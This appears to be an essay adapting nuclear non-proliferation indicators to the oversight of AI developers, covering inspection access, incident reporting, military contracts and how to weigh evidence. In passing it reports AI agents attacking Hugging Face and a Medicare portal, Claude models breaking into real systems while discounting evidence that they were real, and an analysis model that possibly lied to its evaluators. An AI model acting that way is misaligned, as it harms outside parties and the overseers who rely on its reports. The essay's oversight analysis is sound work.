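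California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. Both laws rely mainly on what companies publish or report, and neither sets up routine inspections like the IAEA's.

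### Turning cooperation into things an observer can record

Unless developers share a common duty to cooperate with inspectors, critics can define "lack of cooperation" however they like. It would be better to record specific conduct in the same way for every developer.

| Item | What to record | What would need explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Days between an evaluator's first use of the finished model and its release | Much less time than competitors give, or than the company gave before |
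| Access to internal models | Which models in heavy internal use an evaluator could test | The most heavily used model is off limits |
| Response time | Days from a written question to a usable answer | Delays that grow as the questions become more specific |
| Incident reporting delay | Days from discovery until the victim and the authorities hear | The victim learns of it from somebody else |
| Protection of staff | What staff may tell evaluators, and what later happens to those who do | Punishment under a rule that nobody had written down |
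| Commitments withdrawn | The date, the notice given and any replacement | Withdrawal shortly before the commitment would have applied |

The most reliable comparison is probably with a company's own past. Developers differ in size, customers and the laws that apply to them, but those differences do not explain why one company gave evaluators four weeks with one model and three days with the next, so the company has to explain the change.

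### OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented case is the investigation that followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

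OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed questions did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the terms. For intellectual property reasons, it allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the published report, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

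The investigators also could not test the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a reasonable precaution with a model that has attacked another company. An inspector could ask for the access records to check this explanation, or ask to run the model on an isolated machine.

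In other respects OpenAI gave more than it had promised. The original plan was for two days on site. When METR pointed out gaps in its data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and expanded the set of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. It also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators questioned nine researchers in some depth and found the staff forthcoming.

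METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits, which it used to run GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on transcripts far too long for people to read. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR says it cannot rule out that the model lied in some of its analysis. The IAEA avoids a similar dependence by installing its own seals and cameras.

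METR also depends on OpenAI for future access. It acknowledges in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would feel much less of that pressure.

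OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters were still undisclosed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, praised the investigators but objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation when the terms were so restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law should require it after sufficiently severe incidents.

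OpenAI does well here on response time but badly on scope, because it limited METR's investigation to three weeks that it chose. A state that restricted the IAEA in this way would clearly be obstructing it. OpenAI had no duty to admit anybody, so the restriction is weak evidence that it was hiding something. But METR could not rule out comparable events outside those dates, and did not claim to have done so.

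### Late notice, dismissals and withdrawn promises

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A delay of around three months is much longer than California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours, but those limits start when a company discovers an incident or establishes that one has occurred, and an agent's actions may go unnoticed in millions of pages of logs. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June. This pattern could arise if a company found a batch of old incidents in one late review, or if it had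 known about them all along. An investigator would need the date on which an employee first saw evidence of each incident to tell which had happened.

The dispute over staff is harder to judge. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found the researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's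 messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

An outsider cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the policies and the messages. A company may legitimately punish an employee for passing on secrets that an evaluator did not need, but it could also use a vague secrecy rule to punish an inconvenient witness. It would help to know whether OpenAI had told its staff in writing what they could say to METR, and whether the three said more than that.

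Even a justified dismissal can make other employees more guarded, and the next evaluator may then learn less even if the company grants every formal request. Staff are among the few people who can tell an evaluator what to ask for. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but not those who report it to a private evaluator such as METR.

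Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

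Anthropic deserves credit for reaching an unflattering conclusion about its own product. But it chose which records to search and assessed them itself, so outsiders have to rely on its count of four incidents. British government testers reported a separate incident involving a Claude model. Cases that outsiders find are especially valuable because they help check how complete a company's own list is.

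In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its unilateral promises to pause development under certain conditions. Critics cited this in a public statement that November, The Next Web reported. Later that month, Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that a company may still pause after giving up a promise to do so. But the promise had also let outsiders know in advance what should happen and notice if it didn't.

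### Innocent reasons to refuse

A cautious AI developer would limit inspections for several reasons. Its methods can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and its customers send it medical records, legal papers and unreleased software. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a thief could bribe or deceive. Testing a model without its safeguards also requires letting outsiders use it in its most dangerous form.

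The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the corresponding problem between states in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state's security. They find this trade-off in Iraq's dealings with inspectors after the Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

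An inspection can satisfy both sides only if a state can show inspectors enough to detect cheating without putting itself at risk. Otherwise, honest states will refuse along with dishonest ones, so others learn almost nothing from a refusal. For AI, inspectors must see a lot because training looks like serving customers, but a state can safely show them little because the same data centres hold many unrelated secrets.

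Daley proposes designing inspections so that an inspector can confirm compliance without learning secrets. Nuclear engineers have tried this with warheads. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. For AI, an evaluator might run a secret set of test questions on a model inside the developer's building and take away only the score.

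A company's refusal would be more informative if the inspector's test revealed no code, data or weights, because trade secrets would no longer explain it. The company might still doubt that the test protects its secrets, but it could then say which part it distrusts and suggest a change. A company that rejects every version without proposing another would come close to the kind of refusal Carlson has in mind.

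The proposal works least well for investigating unexpected events, where inspection would matter most. A score can show that a model passed a test, but investigators cannot specify in advance which facts they will need to explain something unexpected. To find out why an agent attacked Hugging Face, METR had to read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI regards as valuable property. Anthropic likewise redacted most of what METR found most informative in its October assessment.

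Two signs would still help distinguish caution from evasion. A company sincerely worried about secrets can be expected to offer something in place of what it refuses, such as a visit on its own premises or an evaluator both sides trust. It should also be consistent about what it withholds, since a developer that gives a figure to investors but not to an evaluator bound to secrecy can hardly be protecting a trade secret.

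### When the cloud company cannot open the door

Commercial clouds make it unclear who has refused an inspection. An inspector who suspects that a customer is training an undeclared model might ask the cloud company to show what the chips are running. The company may not hold the keys to the customer's encrypted data. Its contract may also forbid it to look at the data, which may belong to patients or bank clients who have never dealt with the cloud company or its customer. If the customer is a government agency, opening the computing job could be a crime.

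In such a case, the cloud company's answer is not evidence of obstruction. The company can cooperate fully by handing over its own billing and traffic records. The inspector then has to ask the customer to open the job. If the customer could do so under confidential conditions but declines, the customer is the one refusing inspection.

A developer could exploit this division by telling inspectors that the machines belong to a cloud company, which could truthfully tell them that it cannot read the data. This would be much harder in a nuclear programme, because one government is responsible for all of it.

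Cloud companies could close much of the gap through their contracts. Any customer renting more than a certain number of linked chips would agree beforehand to let an approved inspector examine its jobs, under stated conditions and with protection for its own customers' data. If all the large clouds used the same clause, refusing to sign would be a little like refusing the additional protocol, since most ordinary customers of that size would have signed. The clause would not cover a company that builds its own data centres, so a regulator would have to impose the same duty on it directly.

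### How disclosure can make an honest developer look worse

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from the companies responsible. If observers count reported incidents, they will penalise the developers that look hardest for problems and report what they find. Suppose one company has ten incidents and reports nine, while another has forty and reports four. The first will appear more than twice as dangerous, although it has had a quarter as many incidents.

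South Korea's additional protocol came into force in February 2004, and that August the country told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. The disclosure led to a special investigation and months of bad publicity. The agency's board expressed serious concern that November but did not report South Korea to the Security Council. This was sensible, because a harsher response would have encouraged other states to leave old experiments out of their declarations.

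An observer could estimate what share of its incidents an AI developer reports by using the incidents that outsiders find independently. If victims, government testers and journalists discover ten incidents at a company, and it had already reported eight of them, it is probably reporting about 80 per cent of incidents of that kind. The estimate is rough, because outsiders mostly find incidents that affect other people's systems and will miss those that stay inside the company. But it measures the company's candour separately from how many incidents it has, and the company can improve its result only by reporting more.

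Regulators could also treat an incident more leniently if the developer reports it promptly than if somebody else exposes it. They should not excuse the underlying harm, or a company could behave recklessly and confess each time. Until reporting is rewarded in some such way, having few published incidents should count for very little in a developer's favour, because the developer may be safe or may not have looked.

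## Motive and military involvement

An observer who cannot see inside a programme can still ask whether its owner has a reason to want a weapon. Carlson's eighth indicator is that the state is in a region of tension, or in other strategic circumstances that could motivate it to pursue nuclear weapons. His ninth is that parts of the military are involved in operating a programme the state calls civil.

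### How Carlson judges motive

States may want nuclear weapons for prestige, for influence over other states or to deter an attack. Carlson accepts that these motives are political sentiments, but argues that they arise from circumstances an outsider can verify. He would ask whether a state lies in a region of tension, is in a military or political confrontation, and faces a threat or believes it does. The threat can be economic, cultural or religious as well as military. In a later paper on the Asia-Pacific, Carlson (2021) adds instability and uncertainty to the factors that contribute to proliferation.

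Carlson's main evidence is the six states that the IAEA had found in non-compliance by 2015. Four were in the Middle East, counting Libya, and a fifth was North Korea. Only Romania was outside the regions he names. But most states in the Middle East have never had a nuclear weapons programme, so an analyst who suspected a state because it was in the region would usually be wrong.

An alliance, such as Japan's, is evidence against hedging because the protector reduces its ally's need for a bomb and keeps watch on it. Carlson warns that a state could pass every test when it begins to enrich uranium and fail years later because its region has become more dangerous.

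### The same pressures on every developer

A company has competitors rather than a region, and they can overtake it quickly. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the chief technology official at the US Department of Defense, told reporters that the leading AI developer changes every month, and perhaps every week. He was explaining why the department wanted several suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A developer that falls behind could lose even a government customer.

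Competition between the United States and China adds a second motive. In a May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department said that it and eight companies share a conviction that American leadership in AI is "indispensable to national security". Washington already restricts the chips Chinese developers can buy, and they worry that it could restrict more.

Investors are a third source of pressure. For example, Anthropic's commitments to future computing will pay off only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, so it has a strong financial reason to keep improving its models.

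By Carlson's questions, every leading developer is therefore in a region of tension, so this indicator cannot distinguish one from another. More fundamentally, competition does not reveal a company's purpose in the way that hostile neighbours can reveal a state's. Hostile neighbours give a state a reason to want a bomb but little reason to want cheaper electricity, so their presence is evidence that an enrichment plant is meant for weapons. Competition gives a company the same reason to build a better shopping assistant as to build a model that could cause mass harm, and the two would often be the same model.

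Motive might still help an observer decide when to look. A company that is running out of money, or has just lost its lead to a rival, has more reason than usual to skip a safety test. The observer would be comparing the company with its own past, so it wouldn't matter that all its competitors are under pressure too.

The closest equivalent to an alliance would be an arrangement that made falling behind less damaging. For example, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. If developers could rely on one another to do this, each would have less reason to race. A binding limit on all of them would have a similar effect, and its auditors would provide oversight as an ally does. A defence contract does not reduce the incentive to race, because a department that moves its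 work to whichever developer is ahead rewards racing.

### When the aim is public

Carlson's indicators are meant to find a purpose that a state is concealing, but several AI developers state theirs publicly. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the company as a superintelligence research company before anything else. A month later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta set out a plan to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, and acknowledged that it would raise new safety concerns. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan.

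The developers also give safety reasons for building what they say could be dangerous. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be at the frontier. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) applies a similar argument to the country. The company expects its technology to "introduce new risks in the world" and wants the people who defend the United States to have the best tools. Like the case for a nuclear deterrent, these arguments hold that each party must build the technology because others will. The developers may be sincere, but a company that only wanted to win would give the same reasons.

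This leaves few hidden purposes to find. If a state announced that it was building a nuclear bomb so that a responsible country would have the first one, other governments would not need nine indicators to infer its intentions, and would instead argue about whether to let it go ahead.

The indicator can still reveal a gap between what a company says it is doing and what it pays for. Carlson counts both a state's actions and its statements as evidence of its motives, and a developer's budget records its actions. The 6 per cent of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety work in July looks low for a company whose reason for being at the frontier is safety, but nobody has established what the right share is. Safety research may depend more on people than on chips, and some general research also makes models safer.

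A trend would be easier to interpret. If the share fell to 3 per cent while the company's public warnings grew more urgent, the company would have to explain why. An observer could also compare promises with spending on particular capabilities. If a developer said it made office software but was paying laboratories for data on how viruses spread, it would have something close to the concealed purpose Carlson had in mind.

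### Four kinds of military involvement

Carlson's ninth indicator refers to military involvement "in the operation" of a civil programme, which is narrower than having a military customer. He also notes that the NPT implicitly allows some military uses of nuclear energy, such as naval propulsion, because it bans only explosive devices. The public record on AI contains at least four arrangements that a careless reader of the indicator would treat as one.

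| Arrangement | Example from 2025–26 | Who decides what the developer trains |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a general model to a defence ministry | Chatbots on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform | The developer |
| Hosting military work on a commercial cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle on classified networks | The developer; the host has no say |
| Building or adapting models for classified use | Prototype contracts with four developers | The developer and the ministry, for those models |
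| Military direction of a civil laboratory | No clear public case among the leading developers | The military |

Sales of general models are the most common form of military involvement, and an observer can infer the least from them. The War Department reported in May 2026 that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil in five months. For much of this work, the armed forces have a worse tool than the public. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer got as much done as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect a model to an inbox.

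Cloud hosting is harder to assess because the same companies serve military and civilian customers. Sharing a cloud provider with the military is not evidence that a customer does military work, just as sharing an electricity grid with an army base is not. Classified work usually runs on isolated machines, so the two groups mainly share the operator, its staff and its chip orders. An observer cannot tell from those orders which chips will be used for classified work.

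That boundary matters more than who the customer is. A cloud company cannot show an inspector a classified job, so a developer or ministry could put a training run in the classified part of a cloud to avoid inspection. Governments could reduce this risk by declaring how many chips the classified part of each cloud contains, without revealing any of the work. An inspector would then know the largest run that could be hidden there.

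### Models built for the Pentagon

In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The news site The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses range from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and all four contracts provide for each company and the Pentagon to exchange information.

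OpenAI has published part of its later contract for classified networks, signed on 27 February 2026. The company names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract's wording is looser, allowing "all lawful purposes" and barring the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in a letter to the defence secretary, points out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Warren asks how it decides what is appropriate.

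OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. As a further safeguard, the company runs the model only in the cloud, never on a weapon's computer, with its safety filters in place and its security-cleared staff involved. This is probably a better safeguard than the contract's wording, because OpenAI can operate it without first winning a dispute over what the contract means. But a model in the cloud could help select targets for people or other software to attack.

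The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another disputed phrase, in a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said it was not final. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, but it is suing OpenAI over copyright and so is not a neutral party.

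OpenAI's account is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because the corresponding passage in the February contract is entirely redacted. In any case, a lower refusal rate affects who can use a dangerous ability more than whether the model has it.

In May, the War Department announced that it was extending classified work to eight companies. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and a start-up called Reflection develop models, while Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Nvidia mainly supply cloud computing or chips. Warren asked for the full contracts. She also asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms and why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. Reflection is relevant to Carlson's indicator because, without a public product, it has no civilian business large enough to explain its computing, though it might simply be a young company.

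### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was missing from the May list because of a dispute over permitted uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February. OpenAI signed its classified contract the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

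The courts have disagreed about whether he could do this. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The judge ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a different law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to.

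On 10 September, eight days after the order's 180-day deadline for removing Claude, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models. He also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model.

An observer who scored military involvement by counting contracts would have rated Anthropic among the most worrying developers in February and among the least worrying by October. The rating would have changed because the customer changed, even if Anthropic's research and the abilities of its models stayed the same.

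The refusal is better evidence on Carlson's question. A laboratory under military direction could not have turned down the defence secretary and then taken him to court. The government's response also shows how much pressure a defence ministry can put on a company it does not run. The next company to receive such a demand may be less willing to refuse.

### Chinese developers on an American list

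The public record on Chinese developers is much thinner, and a good deal of it comes from the US government. In June 2026 the Pentagon published a list of 188 "Chinese military companies" that includes Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu (Jamison 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). Listed companies cannot get American defence contracts. Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject the description (Liu 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*).

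Inclusion on the list reflects a rival government's judgment about a company's ties. The list also includes the carmaker BYD and the drone manufacturer DJI, so inclusion does not show that military officers direct an AI laboratory. If China listed American companies on the basis of defence contracts alone, it could include the eight named in the War Department's press release.

American developers' military ties are well documented because the Pentagon announces them, journalists can sue for the contracts, and companies can challenge the government in open court. Outsiders have few such ways to learn about Chinese developers' ties. A simple count of documented ties would therefore probably make American developers look more militarised than Chinese ones, whether or not they are. For a Chinese developer, evidence about who appoints its research managers or controls its largest cluster would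 be more useful than its presence on a foreign list.

### Whether soldiers mean weapons

Military involvement in a nuclear program suggests weapons intent because an electricity company can run its fuel supply without the army. If officers help operate the enrichment plant, it is probably intended for more than electricity, and the officers can also keep its work secret.

Critics of the AI contracts make a similar inference. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that engineers were working with the department on "AI systems for surveillance, targeting, and killing". In her letter, Warren quotes Michael's claim that the May agreements would help personnel "achieve absolute decision superiority", and she takes this as a sign that the department means to use AI for critical tasks such as choosing targets.

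This is good evidence that the Pentagon wants AI for fighting, which it does not hide, but much weaker evidence that anyone is building a model able to cause mass harm. A targeting tool can kill people, including the wrong people, without being able to cause harm on that scale, and a model that could help someone start a pandemic might be useless in a command post. In the nuclear case, by contrast, the dangerous product is usually the one the military wants.

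Military involvement can also have other explanations. Armed forces buy the same software as any large employer. A developer worried about foreign spies stealing its model weights might reasonably ask defence or intelligence agencies for protection. The involvement may even be a form of oversight, since the 2025 contracts require the companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, objects to this. She doubts that developers whose models broke into other companies' networks are fit to help design safeguards, and thinks asking them to report their own risks creates a conflict of interest.

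Khlaaf's objection seems right about the quality of the oversight, but poor oversight does not amount to a plan to build weapons. To tell these explanations apart, an observer would need to know who can order a training run, who can block a release or a publication, and whether the company can end the contract. OpenAI says it could do so if the department broke the terms. A defence ministry that could veto the publication of research with no military use, or reassign a civil team's chips, would be taking part in the operation of the programme in Carlson's sense. Few outsiders could learn this from a contract with the relevant pages redacted.

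### Dangerous models from purely civilian companies

Even for nuclear programmes, the absence of military involvement is not very reassuring, because civilian scientists and politicians can want a bomb too. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from its civil atomic energy establishment, and the armed services had little part in the decision.

An absence of military involvement is even less reassuring for AI, because the money comes from elsewhere. If OpenAI received the full $200 million of its 2025 defence contract in equal parts over two years, it would earn about $42 million in five months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's revenue in the last five months of 2025 was about $6 billion, so the contract would account for 0.7 per cent of it. The value of the later classified agreements is not public, but commercial customers and investors can clearly fund frontier models without a defence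 ministry.

The Hugging Face attack is consistent with this, because it arose from a company's own evaluation of its models. Anthropic kept all its chips when it lost its place on the Pentagon's networks.

A civilian company can also acquire a military role much faster than a state can build an enrichment plant, because the model already exists and cloud companies already have classified networks to run it on. OpenAI signed only a day after Anthropic refused, so an observer who checks once a year could easily miss such a change.

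## What the indicators show when taken together

Under Carlson's rule, one sign is a warning and several are grounds for serious concern. This is good advice only if hidden projects are common enough and the signs are separate pieces of evidence. Probability theory makes both conditions precise.

### How far three signs can move an estimate

A base rate is how often something happens in general. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts*, an article on predicting wars, gives an example from medicine. A pale patient may be ill, but a good doctor also asks how often similar patients turn out to be ill. An analyst who draws a dramatic conclusion from a dramatic sign without checking the base rate commits the base-rate fallacy.

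A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears when the suspicion is true than when it is false. In an invented example, one AI programme in 100 conceals a project to build a dangerous model. A sign appears in half of the programmes that have such a project and in a tenth of those that do not, so its ratio is 5. Among 10,000 programmes, 100 have a hidden project. The sign appears in 50 of these and in 990 of the other 9,900. Only 50 of the 1,040 programmes with the sign, or about 5 per cent, have a hidden project, so an observer who treated the sign as proof would usually be wrong.

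Suppose there are three such independent signs. On average, 12.5 of the 100 hidden projects would show all three, and so would 9.9 of the 9,900 innocent programmes. A programme that shows all three therefore has a probability of 12.5 out of 22.4, or about 56 per cent, of being a hidden project. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 5 three times gives the same answer, 125 to 99.

Signs at an AI developer are often not independent. A company afraid of theft may isolate its data centre, turn evaluators away and keep the centre's address secret. If one sign always comes with the other two, the other two add no evidence and the probability stays at about 5 per cent. Most real cases would fall between full dependence and independence. If the second and third signs each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 once the observer knew about the first, the probability would be about 10 per cent. Under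 Carlson's rule, all of these cases count as the same combination of three signs.

If nearly every large developer shows a sign, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, however alarming the sign is. For example, if 99 per cent of developers with a hidden project are racing to build superintelligence, and so are 98 per cent of those without one, the ratio is 1.01. Even ten independent signs of this kind would raise the probability of a hidden project only from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

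The result also depends heavily on the starting figure.

| Starting probability | After one sign with a ratio of 5 | After three independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 56% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 93% |

Nobody knows which row is right for AI, because there is no list of AI developers' past hidden projects to count. Researchers can count past nuclear programmes, though the count is uncertain. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, point out that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold if different dates are chosen.

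Intuition is a poor guide to likelihood ratios. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability judgments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from NATO countries and their partners. Statements that the officials thought 90 per cent likely to be true were true only 57 per cent of the time, so they gave odds of 9 to 1 when about 4 to 3 was justified. They were especially prone to believing false statements. These were quick survey answers, and officials would take more care over a real assessment, but an analyst who has to guess a likelihood ratio uses the same kind of intuition.

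Two minutes of training made the officials significantly less overconfident. The study also cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 American intelligence judgments about proliferation, which were overconfident at first and improved over time. Analysts of AI developers have had almost no chance to learn this way, because hardly any of their judgments have yet proved right or wrong.

### How nuclear analysts grade their evidence

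The IAEA gives some signs more weight than others. Its Physical Model, an internal reference work on the nuclear fuel cycle, lists the equipment, materials and techniques that go with each process and grades each item as a strong, medium or weak sign of it. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) explains that the grade reflects how specific an item is to one step of the cycle. Agency staff and consultants assign the grades by judgment.

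A grade of this kind expresses a likelihood ratio in words, but for a narrower question than Carlson's. A strong indicator suggests, for example, that a state is running centrifuges, but it does not show what the enriched uranium is for.

Reed and Feldman would add two grades. The first is how necessary an item is. A state can make centrifuge rotors from either maraging steel or carbon fibre, so the absence of one proves little. The second is how relevant an item is to nuclear work in general. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges, is used in several processes and so does not identify any one of them, but an inspector would always want to know about it.

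Both ideas would work for AI. A large cluster of linked chips resembles the gas because it should always be asked about, even though it does not indicate a particular purpose. Data on dangerous viruses resembles the steel because a developer can build a model that is dangerous in other ways without it.

Other researchers have tried to combine such evidence formally. In *Synthesis and evaluation analysis of the physical model indicator information*, Ruan, Carchon and Liu use fuzzy sets, which can handle verbal grades mathematically without turning them into exact probabilities. In *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity*, Coles, Dalton and colleagues (2011) built a Bayesian network, a set of linked factors in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. In their network, the risk that a state will seek a bomb depends on its motivation, its nuclear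 capability and the barriers that treaties and inspections create.

Coles and colleagues tested the network on historical data for more than 150 countries and compared its output with a classification of each country as not interested in nuclear weapons, exploring them, pursuing them or acquiring them. Technical and social factors together gave better predictions than either kind alone, which supports Carlson's decision to include motive alongside technical indicators such as enrichment plants. Coles and colleagues admit that their models are not perfectly calibrated. The test was also fairly easy, because the experts who supplied the probabilities already knew the outcomes.

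Checks on similar work are even weaker. *The Lifecycle of Bayesian Network Models Developed for Multi-Source Signature Assessment* describes a model from the same laboratory. Its developers validated it by asking whether it helped non-experts reach conclusions similar to those of experts, who could also be wrong. *Assessing State Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* demonstrates its network on a generic state instead of a real one. None of these methods supplies ratios that an observer could apply to an AI developer. Their main advantage over Carlson's rule is that they make analysts write down how much weight they give each sign, so that others can dispute it.

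The IAEA also draws conclusions of different strengths. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with an additional protocol in force. For 61 others, it concluded this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. It was not accusing those states of hiding anything. An AI inspector could similarly confirm a company's declared jobs without concluding that the company has no undeclared chips.

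### The nine indicators in three settings

In the table, an indicator "keeps" its meaning if it points to a hidden purpose about as well as it does for a nuclear programme. It "changes" if an observer has to ask a different question to learn much from it, and it "loses" its meaning if programmes without a hidden purpose show it nearly as often as programmes with one.

| Indicator | Nuclear measure | AI measure | Who can observe it | Commercial cloud | Dedicated AI developer | Hidden state project |
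|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Excess capacity | Enrichment compared with reactors' needs | Chips compared with customers' and research needs | Developer and cloud operator; outsiders only roughly | Loses: owners build before demand and can rent out the surplus | Loses: research has no fixed requirement | Keeps: no customers to explain the chips |
| (ii) Stockpiles | Enriched uranium or plutonium beyond fuel needs | Idle chips; undeclared models | Suppliers for chips; the developer for models | Loses: the ordinary backlog is millions of chips | Changes: one undeclared model matters more than any quantity | Changes: a thief leaves the original weights behind |
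| (iii) Illicit procurement | Black-market parts | Smuggled chips; covert copying of models | Customs, suppliers, model providers | Changes: it concerns the cloud's owner, not the tenants | Loses: firms shut out of the market want chips for ordinary products | Changes: the buyer's identity matters more than the broken rule |
| (iv) Unusual facilities | Reactors or refuelling suited to plutonium | Networks or traffic that do not fit the stated use | Satellites for buildings; the operator for traffic | Changes: only the operator can compare tenants | Loses: dense networks and long runs are normal | Keeps: a disguised site needs explaining |
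| (v) Inspection problems | Violations; refusal of the additional protocol | Restricted evaluators, late reports, gaps in logs | Evaluators, regulators, staff | Changes: the operator may be unable to open a customer's job | Changes: the best comparison is with the company's own past | Keeps: but only if the state has agreed to declare its sites |
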